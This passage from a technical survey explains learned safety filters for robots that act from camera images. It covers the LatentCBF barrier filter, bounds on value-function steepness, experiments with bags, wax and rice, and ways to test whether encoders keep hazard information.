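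The other problem is that the critic may be trained on few examples of the actions LatentCBF has to evaluate, such as dragging the bag along the table. During training, the fallback policy chooses the actions in the imagined rollouts, and it may never grasp the bag. A switching filter also depends on the critic, but LatentCBF's search for a nearby action probably makes errors more harmful. If the critic overrates even one dangerous action close to the nominal one, the filter may pick it.

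Standard remedies in reinforcement learning don't fix this. Many algorithms lower the values of unfamiliar actions to keep the policy from exploiting errors. This usually gives a good policy, but it doesn't make the values accurate, and a barrier filter needs accurate values to compare actions.

### A bound on the steepness of the value function

The team also proved a theorem about the link between the margin and the value function. It uses Lipschitz constants, which measure how steep a function can be. If the margin has the constant L_l, its values at two states differ by at most L_l times the distance between the states. L_V is the same constant for V. L_f describes the dynamics: if two states are a distance d apart and the robot takes the same action in both, the next states are at most L_f × d apart. The theorem states that

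L_V ≤ L_l × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ L_f)}, provided that γ L_f < 1,

where γ is the discount.

The proof compares the values of two states a distance d apart. If the minimum in the discounted equation is the present margin, the values differ by at most L_l × d. If it is the future value, they differ by at most (1 − γ) L_l × d from the present margin plus γ L_V L_f × d from the next states. Because L_V is the smallest constant for which the values always differ by at most L_V × d, L_V ≤ (1 − γ) L_l + γ L_f L_V. Solving for L_V gives the fraction in the theorem, but only if 1 − γ L_f is positive.

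When L_f is 1 or less, small differences don't grow and V is never steeper than the margin. When L_f is 1.05, a difference can double in about 14 steps. V can be up to 1.8 times as steep as the margin with a discount of 0.9, and up to 20 times as steep with 0.95. With a discount of 0.99, γ L_f is 1.04, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no bound.

This is a serious restriction because safety filters need discounts close to 1 to detect distant dangers. The theorem applies only if L_f is below about 1.005 at LatentCBF's discount of 0.995, or below about 1.0001 at the original candy-bag filter's discount of 0.9999. Physical contact easily pushes L_f above these limits, because a tiny difference in position can decide whether the arm hits a block or misses it. The theorem also assumes that the robot knows its exact state and that its dynamics contain no randomness. The team acknowledges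 that these assumptions may not hold in a world model's latent space.

The result is also only an upper bound. When its conditions hold, a gentle margin guarantees a gentle value function, but the result does not rule out getting one from a steep margin too. The team uses it to motivate smoothing the margin, though the case for doing so rests mainly on their experiments.

### Training and running LatentCBF

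The smoother margin uses the same safe and failure labels as before. Its training loss comes from a type of image generator, the Wasserstein GAN, in which one network learns to tell real images from generated ones without its score changing too abruptly. For the margin function l, the loss is

L = λ_W × (average l over failures − average l over safe images) + λ_gp × average of (‖∇l‖ − β)² + λ_sign × L_sign.

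The first term pushes the scores of safe images up and those of failures down. The second is a gradient penalty, which picks a random point on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one and penalises any difference between the margin's slope there and a chosen value β. Adding a constant to l changes neither term, so they cannot determine where the margin crosses zero. The last term, the original hinge loss with δ = 0, fixes that crossing point.

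In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest single-step change in the margin from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, with an F1 score of 0.991 compared with 0.981. Fewer false alarms offset a rise in missed failures, the more dangerous kind of error, from about 5% with the ordinary margin to about 7% with the smoothed one.

A smooth margin doesn't measure physical distance. The penalty controls slopes along straight lines in latent space, and a point halfway between an intact bag and a spill may not match any possible scene. A margin of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean the bag is twice as far from spilling as it would be at 0.2.

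To improve the critic, the team has the nominal policy choose the actions in half of the eight-step imagined rollouts and the fallback policy choose them in the other half. In the nominal half, the nominal policy also chooses the next action used in the critic's update. The critic's values there probably lean towards the outcome of continuing with the nominal policy, which is worse than that of the best escape, so the filter may become somewhat more cautious.

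A drawback of mixing the data is that the filter then depends on the nominal policy. LatentCBF needs this policy during training and assumes that it will not change. With a new policy, the filter would still run, but its critic might again have to evaluate actions unlike those in its training data.

At run time, the filter still has to find the nearest action that passes. This is easy if the action enters the dynamics linearly. Castañeda and colleagues used such dynamics, so their search becomes a quadratic program that a computer can solve about 1,000 times a second. LatentCBF's critic is a neural network without this structure, so the filter checks many candidate actions and picks the nearest one that passes.

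Each action of the robot arm has seven numbers, so trying ten values for each number would give ten million candidates. The team instead uses 7,600 candidates, 400 on each of 19 lines. Many of the lines lead from the nominal action towards the fallback action or towards zero, and some change only one direction of movement. For example, one candidate keeps the nominal policy's sideways slide but removes its upward pull.

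The critic rates all 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. Predicting the next latent state for each candidate before rating it took 41 milliseconds for 10 candidates and 115 for 30, and the card ran out of memory at 50.

If no candidate passes, the fallback policy takes over, and LatentCBF works much like a switching filter. This can happen when V(z) has dropped below ε. Suppose V(z) is 0.01, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85. The fallback action gives −0.04 on the left side of the inequality, but the right side is −0.034, so even the fallback action fails the check.

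### Results in simulation and on the robot

In the simulation, a car had to drive past two round obstacles using images and its heading. The nominal policy avoided a collision in 41 of 100 runs. The team then tested each kind of filter with each kind of margin. Whenever a filter changed the steering, they recorded the size of the change, which could be at most 4.

| Filter | Average change, ordinary margin | Runs without collision | Average change, smoothed margin | Runs without collision |
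|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 | 97% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Barrier | 1.3 | 97% | 1.1 | 100% |

The barrier filter's changes were 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the smoothed margin, but only 13% smaller with the ordinary margin. Part of the difference arises because smoothing increased the switching filter's changes from 1.5 to 2.0. LatentCBF made changes about 27% smaller than those of a switching filter with the ordinary margin.

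The averages include only the steps at which a filter intervened. A barrier filter is designed to intervene earlier and may do so more often, so smaller changes on average don't necessarily mean less interference over the whole drive. The results do support the argument about saturated margins. Raising α from 0.7 to 0.95 reduced the average change from 1.3 to 1.1 with the smoothed margin, but left it at 1.3 with the ordinary margin.

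On the real robot, the team first had the arm grip the closed end of the bag and repeat a fixed diagonal lift. Without a filter, the bag spilled every time. The switching filter barely let the arm move, while LatentCBF removed most of the upward motion, so the bag slid along the table. A version trained without the nominal policy's actions moved erratically and spilled in 20% of runs. This suggests that the mixed training data matter for safety as well as smoothness.

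The main test used a nominal policy trained on 215 demonstrations, some with safe grasps at the open end and others with unsafe grasps at the closed end. The team ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions. The policy always acted unsafely from the first position, always acted safely from the second, and varied its grasp from the third. Each cell below gives the percentages of runs that ended in a spill, a stall and a safe lift, in that order.

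| Filter | First position | Second position | Third position | All 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 85 / 0 / 15 | 62 / 0 / 38 |
| Switching | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Barrier, ordinary margin | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 85 / 15 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 60 / 40 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

LatentCBF lifted the bag safely in 48 of the 60 runs, compared with 23 for the switching filter. Both filters used the same value function, so the gain comes from how they intervened. The barrier filter with the ordinary margin did no better overall than the switching filter, which is expected if a saturated margin makes the two behave alike.

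The overall success rate depends on the starting positions. Most of the gain came from the first position, where success rose from 2 runs to 20. From the second, there was nothing for any filter to correct. Zero spills in 60 runs is also compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 6%, and that bound applies only to these three positions.

LatentCBF still stalled in 12 of the 20 runs from the third position. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes pushed the robot into situations missing from the nominal policy's demonstrations, where the policy could not finish the task. A barrier filter can steer a policy towards a safe grasp, but the policy must be able to finish from there. The weak policy in the original candy-bag test had learned only the closed-end grasp, so it would probably still have stalled with LatentCBF.

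The nearest safe action can also be a poor choice in the long run. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that the usual barrier filter minimises the present correction without accounting for how many later corrections it will cause. *FAITH* (2026) adds that the nearest action may be bad for the task, that sampling requires a lot of computation when actions have many dimensions, and that the rule doesn't define the least harmful action when none passes. LatentCBF uses its fallback policy in this last case, but its filter doesn't account for the robot's goal.

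LatentCBF does not certify that the real robot is safe. Its margin, value function and world model are all learned, which the team says rules out a formal guarantee. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) show in *Latent Safety Filters* that even a barrier that is valid in latent space needs extra margins to account for the model's errors and any information the encoder discards.

### Learning a barrier directly from labels

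LatentCBF gets its barrier by solving the reachability equation. Anand and Kolathaya (2025), in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, skip this step and train a barrier together with a controller. Their world model is designed much like DINO-WM. They trained it on 50,000 steps of random actions, then collected about 250 trajectories to train the barrier and the controller.

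Their barrier B has the opposite sign, so it should be zero or less in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. One part of the loss penalises B for having the wrong sign on labelled images. Another penalises the controller if the world model predicts that the controller's action will increase B. If B never rises, a system that starts in the safe set can't enter the unsafe set. A third part keeps the controller close to a policy that the user supplies.

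This method needs labels that are harder to produce. LatentCBF only needs labels for which images show a failure, but Anand and Kolathaya also need a set of states from which the system can stay safe. For a pendulum, they labelled states as safe if it was within 15 degrees of upright and moving slowly, and as unsafe if it was more than 90 degrees from upright or moving fast. They left the rest unlabelled. For a car, they labelled every position outside a square around the obstacle as safe, whatever the heading, but a car just outside the square and driving straight at the obstacle may not have room to turn. Reachability solves the problem of finding which states are truly safe, and Nakamura and colleagues criticise earlier latent barriers for assuming that these states are already known.

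The loss also contains no positive δ, so it does not rule out a barrier that is zero everywhere. Training evidently avoided this solution, since plots of the trained barriers show that they separate safe from unsafe regions.

In simulation, the pendulum's controller returned it from unsafe states to the safe region, and the car drove around the obstacle to its goal. Anand and Kolathaya show example trajectories but no failure rates. The safety proof requires the barrier to meet its condition in every state, but training checks the condition only on samples, using the world model's predictions. Anand and Kolathaya acknowledge that the method encourages safe behaviour without guaranteeing it. The method also produces a particular controller rather than a filter that can correct any other policy.

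### Barriers in latent motion planning

Two papers from November 2026 use barriers in a different kind of latent space, with no camera images and no model of how the world responds to actions. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) compresses a robot arm's joint angles and gripper position into a code of seven numbers. A planner changes this code step by step until the gripper reaches its target, and each step becomes a waypoint of the arm's path. An earlier version of the planner avoided obstacles by adding a collision classifier's output to the objective it minimized. That output was nearly flat far from an obstacle and very steep close to it, much like the margin functions that cause problems for LatentCBF.

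Ravula and Ramesh replaced the classifier with a learned barrier B. It learns from labelled arm positions and from the steps of a planner that ignores obstacles. If the next code z would break the barrier condition, the filter moves it along the gradient of B to

z + κ ∇B(z), where κ = (B_target − B(z))/‖∇B(z)‖²,

and B_target is the lowest value the condition allows. Suppose that B_target is 0.8, B(z) is 0.5 and the gradient has length 2. Then κ is 0.3/4 = 0.075, and the code moves by 0.15. The formula treats B as a straight slope, so it is accurate only for small corrections. But it needs just one gradient, whereas LatentCBF has to rate thousands of candidates.

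With one fixed obstacle, the barrier planner succeeded in 75.6% of 500 tests, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. With four possible obstacle positions, it succeeded in 83.8%. Both extremes of α worked badly in the fixed-obstacle task. When the planner could not let the barrier value fall, it corrected 91% of its steps and often failed to reach the target. When it could let the value fall as far as zero, it reached the target 99% of the time, but only 58% of its plans avoided collisions.

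With random obstacles, success fell to 33%. The barrier was meant to replace the classifier planner, which had succeeded in 70.5% of 1,000 random tests when the team reproduced it under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh blame too little training data and the use of data from a planner without corrections. The corrected planner visited different states, and the average barrier value before correction was −0.28, which is on the unsafe side. When the value starts out negative, a step can satisfy the barrier condition and still end in an unsafe state.

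The barrier itself does not guarantee safety, but a separate geometric program measures the distance between the arm and the obstacles at every waypoint of the finished plan. This certifies the plan only at the waypoints, and only if the geometric model is correct. The tests did not require a check for collisions between waypoints. A robot could use such a program to reject bad plans before it moves. No comparable program exists for spilled sweets, because nobody has modeled their geometry.

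*Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) addresses paths that need more than a small correction. If a new obstacle blocks the route below a shelf, pushing each waypoint to the nearest free spot may leave the robot stuck in front of the obstacle, even though a route above the shelf is open. In this method, a latent code represents a whole path, and similar codes should give similar paths. The method first changes the code to find a safer route, then corrects any waypoints still too close to the obstacle.

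The first stage needs a single safety score for the path. If b_k is the safety margin at waypoint k after subtracting a chosen buffer, the score is

m = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β b_k).

This is a smooth version of the lowest margin on the path. It is never higher than the true minimum and at most log(N)/β lower, where N is the number of waypoints. For 64 waypoints and β = 50, the gap is at most 0.083. The smooth score's gradient depends on all the waypoints, so the method can use it to improve the whole path.

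Zhang and colleagues proved that the first stage reaches a safe path in a finite time, and that any improvement it makes lowers the limits on how long the second stage takes and how much it must change. In their navigation and robot-arm experiments, the method stayed safe and reached its goals more often than filters that correct only the waypoints. The main proofs cover the waypoints, with an extension to the path between them, and require a known formula for the safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. They also assume that small changes in the code change the path only by a limited amount, which training encourages but does not guarantee. The finite-time result also assumes that any unsafe code can be improved by some small change. This assumption can fail if the routes above and below the shelf have very different codes and every path between them hits the shelf, in which case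 the first stage may never find the open route.

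## Checking that the latent state contains the hazard

A safety filter bases its decision on the latent state and the proposed action. If two situations have the same latent state, the filter makes the same decision about an action in both, even if the action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this problem state aliasing. A better classifier or critic does not help if it uses the same latent state, because its input is identical in both situations.

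Aliasing has two possible causes. The sensors may not have recorded the difference between the two states, as when an opaque bottle full of rice looks the same in a photograph as an empty one. Fixing this requires another sensor. Alternatively, the sensors may have recorded the difference and the encoder discarded it, in which case a new encoder can recover it.

Accurate predictions do not rule out aliasing. Mootz and colleagues constructed a system that becomes arbitrarily unsafe even though its latent dynamics model makes no errors. They use the term "fiber defect" for how far true safety can fall among states that share a latent state.

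### Hazards that the sensors miss

Kim and colleagues studied what filters do when their sensors miss the hazard. They began with a simulated vehicle that drives over a hot plate and fails if it gets too hot. A thermal camera shows the vehicle's temperature at all times, but in the colour images the vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the plate.

With both cameras, the fallback policy accelerated off the plate before the vehicle overheated, but with only the colour camera it stayed on the plate. The labels came from the true temperature, but the colour-only classifier could recognise overheating only in images of a burnt vehicle that had already left the plate. In the imagined rollouts, leaving therefore led to recognised failures and staying did not, so the policy learned to stay, even though this did not prevent overheating.

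Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, where the latent state does not show whether the system is failing now. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure once it has happened but lacks the information needed to predict it.

The wax-heating task, in which a pan of wax sits over a hotplate, has an estimation gap because colour images show some of the melting but not the temperature. In the tests, the nominal policy held the pan over the heat, so the wax would overheat unless the fallback policy lifted the pan. The fallback policy lifted it in all 20 trials with both cameras (95% confidence interval 80% to 100%), but in only 3 of 20 with the colour camera alone (4% to 39%). The colour-only filter did take over from the nominal policy, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was.

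### Measuring what an image reveals

To find such gaps before a robot runs, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before seeing the image. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the image contains no information about safety, to 1, when the image fully determines the label.

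The team cannot compute H(Y | X) directly, so it trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of the world model's frozen image encoder to predict the probability of failure for each image. The probe's average logarithmic loss on new recordings is at least H(Y | X), so subtracting this loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

Suppose 30% of images show failures, which makes H(Y) about 0.88 bits. A probe that always predicts a 30% chance of failure also has a loss of 0.88 bits, so it scores 0, even though labeling every image safe would be 70% accurate. A probe with a loss of 0.22 bits would score 0.75.

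| Camera images | Score, simulated vehicle | Score, wax |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Thermal | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Ordinary accuracy makes the colour camera look much better than it is. For the simulated vehicle, the probe correctly classified 86% of colour images and 98% of thermal images.

The wax scores are rough because the team had only 40 held-out recordings and used four of them for the final measurement. A low score could mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder discarded it, or that the linear probe is too simple to extract it. An engineer can narrow down the cause by training a larger network directly on the raw images and labels. If that network also fails with plenty of data, the sensor probably doesn't capture the information.

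The score covers single observations, but a latent state can also carry information from earlier ones, so Kim and colleagues also tested whether the latent state gives the right label after five steps of history. For the simulated vehicle, labels from the colour-only latent state still wrongly marked 10% of all states as unsafe, compared with 3% for the latent state with both cameras.

### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

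Putting a thermal camera on every robot may be too expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third model to reconstruct both colour and thermal images from colour images alone. This method requires a thermal camera only to record training data. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The mutual-information score did not improve. It was 0.15 because the robot's input still contained no temperature reading. But the world model became good at predicting whether a sequence of 16 actions would end safely, with an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received both kinds of images. The model probably learned from the thermal images that a pan on the hotplate keeps warming and a lifted pan does not. That is enough to choose the right action without knowing the current temperature. However, the team could not tell whether the improvement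 came from better latent states or better dynamics.

The filter's timing remained poor. It intervened when the brightness of the wax in the thermal image averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with a thermal camera intervened at an average of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.07, just before the failure limit of 0.75. Lifting a pan too early does little harm, but in a task where every intervention ruins the work, a filter that takes the right action at the wrong time would be much less useful.

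The approach has precedents in reinforcement learning. *PIGDreamer* (2025), for instance, trains a second world model on the simulator's true state, uses it to improve the policy, and then runs the policy without it.

### Rice pouring and the price of calibration

The opaque bottle of rice has a prediction gap because a colour camera can show rice on the table but cannot show whether the bottle is full before the first grains fall. The second world model in this experiment gets some information about the contents from touch sensors on the gripper.

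The nominal policy proposes 16 actions at a time. The filter, a form of the shielding described earlier, predicts the resulting trajectory and takes the highest spill probability along it. If this probability is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight actions and the policy proposes again. Otherwise, the arm stops moving.

The team first let the nominal policy tilt a filled bottle 50 times without interference. The colour-only model predicted a lower failure probability than the model with touch did for many of the action sequences that caused spills.

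This was hard to predict from average accuracy. On ordinary recordings, the colour-only model predicted outcomes with an F1 score of 0.988, and the model with touch scored 0.991. The published rates imply that the two models disagreed on only about 1% of the rollouts. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times as often as the colour-only model.

The team then applied conformal calibration to the 50 spills, with a permitted miss rate of 12%. The ranking rule sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest probability that a model gave to a real spill. This threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model. The team ran each calibrated filter 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

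| Filter | Poured from the filled bottle (spill) | Poured from the empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the permitted miss rate, but the colour-only filter treated the two bottles almost alike and stopped 82% of the harmless pours. Calibration controlled how often this filter missed a spill without giving it any information about the rice.

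Touch can also improve the predictions themselves. According to *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), vision-only models tend to predict that objects will vanish or jump elsewhere when a hand touches them. Adding fingertip sensors raised success by up to 35% in tasks such as pushing and stacking.

If no suitable sensor exists, an engineer can train the filter against the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model. Seo and Bajcsy tested this in a simulated task where a robot tilts one block to slide another off it. They kept the physics constant, so the uncertainty came only from what the images did not show and from the model's errors. The nominal policy failed in 56% of runs without a filter, 39% with an ordinary latent filter, and 18% with the filter trained against the worst outcome.

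### Hazards that the encoder drops

An encoder can discard a hazard that the cameras recorded, because its training may not require it to keep that information. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) studied world models that learn to predict their own next latent state without reconstructing images. Such a model could predict perfectly by giving every image the same latent state. Designers prevent this by adding a training term that forces the latent states to spread out.

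The team proved that this is not enough. Their proof concerns unstable modes, which are the directions in which a small error grows unless a controller corrects it, like the tilt of a pole balanced on end. Take a system with two state variables, u and s, and one action a:

u′ = 1.1u + a and s′ = 0.5s + a.

Without control, u grows by 10% per step, so an error becomes about 117 times larger in 50 steps, while s shrinks towards zero. Suppose the encoder keeps only s. The latent state z then follows z′ = 0.5z + a exactly, so the prediction error is zero. With suitable scaling, z can also have the spread that the extra term requires. An encoder that drops u can therefore achieve the best possible training score, but no controller that uses only z can keep u from growing.

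As a remedy, the team replaces the term that spreads out the latent states with the task of reconstructing a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. In the example, the latent state after two steps is

z″ = 0.25z + 0.5a₁ + a₂.

This is one equation with two unknown actions, so s alone cannot determine them. Adding u gives a second independent equation, and together the two determine both actions. The task therefore pushes the encoder to keep u. For linear systems, the team proved that an encoder that allows exact reconstruction keeps every direction that the actions can influence within the sequence.

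In a simulation with a pole on a cart, a linear feedback controller that used the latent state balanced the pole in none of ten trials when the encoder had the usual training, and in all ten when it was trained with the new task. A planner that searched through imagined action sequences succeeded every time with either encoder, so the usual training had evidently kept some information about the pole, but in a form the linear controller could not use.

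Latent states also often lose speed, which determines whether a robot can still stop in time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained probes to read physical quantities from the latent states of three kinds of world models in simple simulations. Position errors were 0% to 7% in most cases, and velocity errors were 3% to 22%. On this scale, 100% is the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. In the pole task, cutting the input from three frames to one raised the velocity error to about 130% for two of the models, since one frame does not show motion.

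They also compared imagined latent states with the encodings of what actually happened. Across 30 tasks, a model's reward had almost no correlation with the accuracy of its latent states after 30 imagined steps. One reason is that the networks that choose actions can learn to compensate for a poor dynamics model. A safety filter trained in imagination depends directly on the dynamics model, so an agent's good task performance is not enough reason to use its world model for a filter. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) likewise argues that one probe cannot judge both whether a latent state is good for forecasting and whether it is good for choosing actions.

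An encoder trained to reconstruct actions only has to retain information about what the actions can influence. The robot's actions don't move a fixed obstacle, so the encoder can omit the obstacle from the latent state and still reconstruct every action.

### Counting the overlap

This happened in the simulated maze from *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The planner's world model was trained to reconstruct actions in this way, but it still lost information about the block in the ball's path. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, who created the maze, developed a way to measure such losses from recordings.

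Two recorded latent states are almost never exactly equal, so the team cannot simply count how often a safe action and a hazardous one share the same latent state. Instead, it groups similar latent states and does the same with the actions. Each combination of a latent group and an action group is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

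Here is an invented example with 100 safe actions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, and 50 of the 100 safe actions lie in them, so the overlap is 50%.

Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell and must not accept any recorded hazard. It has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe actions in that cell, so it refuses at least 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 safe actions. A filter that refuses only these three cells refuses exactly 50 safe actions, so the overlap is the lowest refusal rate that such a filter can reach. The same argument holds for any number of cells.

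A single hazard can have a large effect on the overlap. If the filter in the example were allowed to miss one hazard in 20, it could accept cell B, and its refusals would fall from 50% to 20%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% with only one cell and zero when each cell contains a single action. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells, but its value alone means little. A trained classifier can also do better than the bound, because it can make different decisions within a cell.

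### Where to use the safety labels

The team used the overlap to compare the three designs introduced earlier, which differ in whether the safety labels train a classifier on the finished world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder beside it. All three received two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity as numbers. In every episode, a block stood in one of the maze's seven free spaces. The block was visible in the images but did not affect the position and velocity numbers, so any failure to represent it came from the encoder.

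The separate encoder was a small network that compressed its input to 20 numbers, four of which were the ball's position and velocity. The planner kept using the original world model, and the filter checked each proposed action with the separate encoder. The team calibrated all three filters to miss 2% of hazards.

| | Classifier on the planner's latent state | Labels added to the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
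|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs that ended at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without any filter. It also touched the walls more often than with the other filters, perhaps partly because those filters stopped the ball in most runs.

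The first column is the most important for judging a filter. The filter met its overall target miss rate of 2% while missing 15% of the hazards caused by the block, because most hazards in the maze come from the walls. If 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block, a filter can miss 15 of those and 5 of the other 900 and still have a miss rate of 2%. A report that gave only the overall rate would not show that the filter missed block hazards much more often than others.

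To confirm this failure to detect the hazard, the team built 600 pairs of scenes. The ball, goal and action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state did not classify both scenes correctly in any pair. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter trained with added labels classified both scenes correctly in 10% of the pairs, and the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86%.

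An engineer could calibrate the threshold on block hazards alone, which would take at least 49 of them for a 2% miss rate. But with the planner's latent state, the filter could catch the hazards in those 116 pairs only by lowering its threshold until it also refused the safe action in each pair.

Adding labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. The team tested only one training run of that model and one weight for the label term, so a heavier weight might work better. The separate encoder's results are firmer because they come from three training runs, but they also come from a single maze. The main finding held with 200 latent groups instead of 100, although the overlap fell to about 0.85 for the planner's latent state, 0.80 with added labels, and 0.37 for the separate encoder.

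Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use the information. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when the team gave it the true state, including the block's position, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder, even though the true state is complete. Training had shaped the encoder's 20 numbers for judging safety, while the classifier had to learn for itself how the raw coordinates relate to safety.

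Using a separate encoder means training a new encoder, as well as a new classifier, for each new kind of hazard. The world model also cannot predict the separate encoder's latent states, so an engineer cannot compute a safety value function for them in imagination. The maze filters did not need a value function because their classifiers learned from simulated braking.

### Pre-trained vision models

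A small team without enough recordings to train a good encoder from scratch can start from a vision model already trained on millions of images, like the DINOv2 network in the candy-bag filter. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, tried four such models, without changing them, on simulated videos of car accidents. The resulting filters were competitive with filters given the vehicles' true positions.

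*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* also examines whether to freeze these models or fine-tune them, which means training them further on the safety task. The team tested the filters in three simulated tasks: a humanoid robot that must put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, a car that drives past two obstacles, and a car that crosses an arena full of hazards. Each table cell gives the average number of time steps per run spent in failure, followed by the share of runs that completed the task.

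| Filter | Humanoid | Car, two obstacles | Car, hazard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 36% | 8.2 / 98% | 61.1 / 100% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.3 / 34% | 5.0 / 98% | 48.6 / 44% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.4 / 44% | 0.6 / 98% | 30.7 / 26% |
| New encoder trained only on safety | 2.8 / 2% | 6.0 / 98% | 36.0 / 28% |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across all the encoders and tasks. In the hazard arena, it also made most of the filters more cautious, so the car reached its goal less often.

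The results in the table come from the version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one vector. The candy-bag filter used a separate encoding of each image patch. With patch encodings, the fine-tuned filter's violations per run rose from 0.4 to 4.6 on the humanoid and from 0.6 to 2.6 with the two obstacles. The team suspects that the much longer patch encoding makes the value function harder to learn from the same amount of data.

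Fine-tuning changes the latent states, so a dynamics model trained on the old ones no longer works. Retraining a world model took one to two days for each encoder and task, so the team avoided it and had the critic score the proposed action directly, without predicting the next latent state. This works if the encoder's input includes speeds, as it did for the humanoid and the car in the arena. A filter that has to infer speeds from earlier images still needs a world model with memory.

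A latent state can also show a hazard clearly and still be hard to predict. With R3M, a vision model trained on first-person videos, the humanoid had 1.9 violations per run when the critic rated the action directly, but 8.1 when the critic rated the world model's prediction of the next state. With DINOv2's patches, rating the prediction instead of the action reduced violations from 3.5 to 1.9. All these encoders were frozen, so the difference came from how well the dynamics model could predict each type of latent state.

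An accurate failure classifier did not guarantee a good filter either. On the humanoid, the classifier that used frozen DINOv2 patches agreed best with the true labels, but the filters that used the summary vector or R3M had fewer violations when the critic rated actions directly. Even the slowest filter took only about 19 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for 50 decisions a second.

### The order of the checks

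A builder should check the sensors first, because no later step can replace a missing measurement. The quickest test is to stage two situations that require different decisions, such as tilting a full bottle and an empty one, and compare the recordings. A network may find differences that people overlook, so the builder should also train one on the raw recordings and safety labels and compute its mutual-information score. If the score stays low even with plenty of data, the robot needs another sensor, at least during training.

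The builder can then compute the same score from the frozen latent state. If the latent score is much lower than the score from the raw recordings, the encoder has probably discarded information about the hazard, and fine-tuning or a separate safety encoder may restore it. The overlap is an easy way to compare the candidates because it needs only labelled recordings. Pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard are a clearer test, if the builder can stage them.

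After checking the encoder, the builder should test the dynamics model by starting imagined rollouts shortly before recorded failures and counting how many of those failures the model predicts. Ordinary recordings are a poor test because easy cases dominate the average. This check covers only situations like the recorded ones, so unfamiliar situations also need out-of-distribution detection.

The builder should calibrate the filter only after the latent state has passed these checks, because a calibrated filter can meet its overall miss rate with any latent state, including one that no longer represents the block. The builder should then measure the misses separately for each kind of hazard, and the share of safe actions the filter refuses. Finally, the builder should run the robot and watch what the fallback policy does after it takes over, because the colour-only wax filter intervened but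 then usually left the pan on the hotplate.

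## Guarding against a world model that is wrong

Even if the latent state contains the hazard, the latent dynamics model may predict the wrong future from it. The safety value function and the fallback policy learn from these predictions, so they learn the mistakes too. The risk is highest in out-of-distribution situations, which are unlike the model's training data.

### How prediction errors become filter errors

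Nakamura and colleagues caused such an error on purpose in their car benchmark by training a world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The filter computed from this model marked states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the obstacle, although the real car could have made that turn. This error makes a filter too cautious, which at least shows up quickly as needless interventions.

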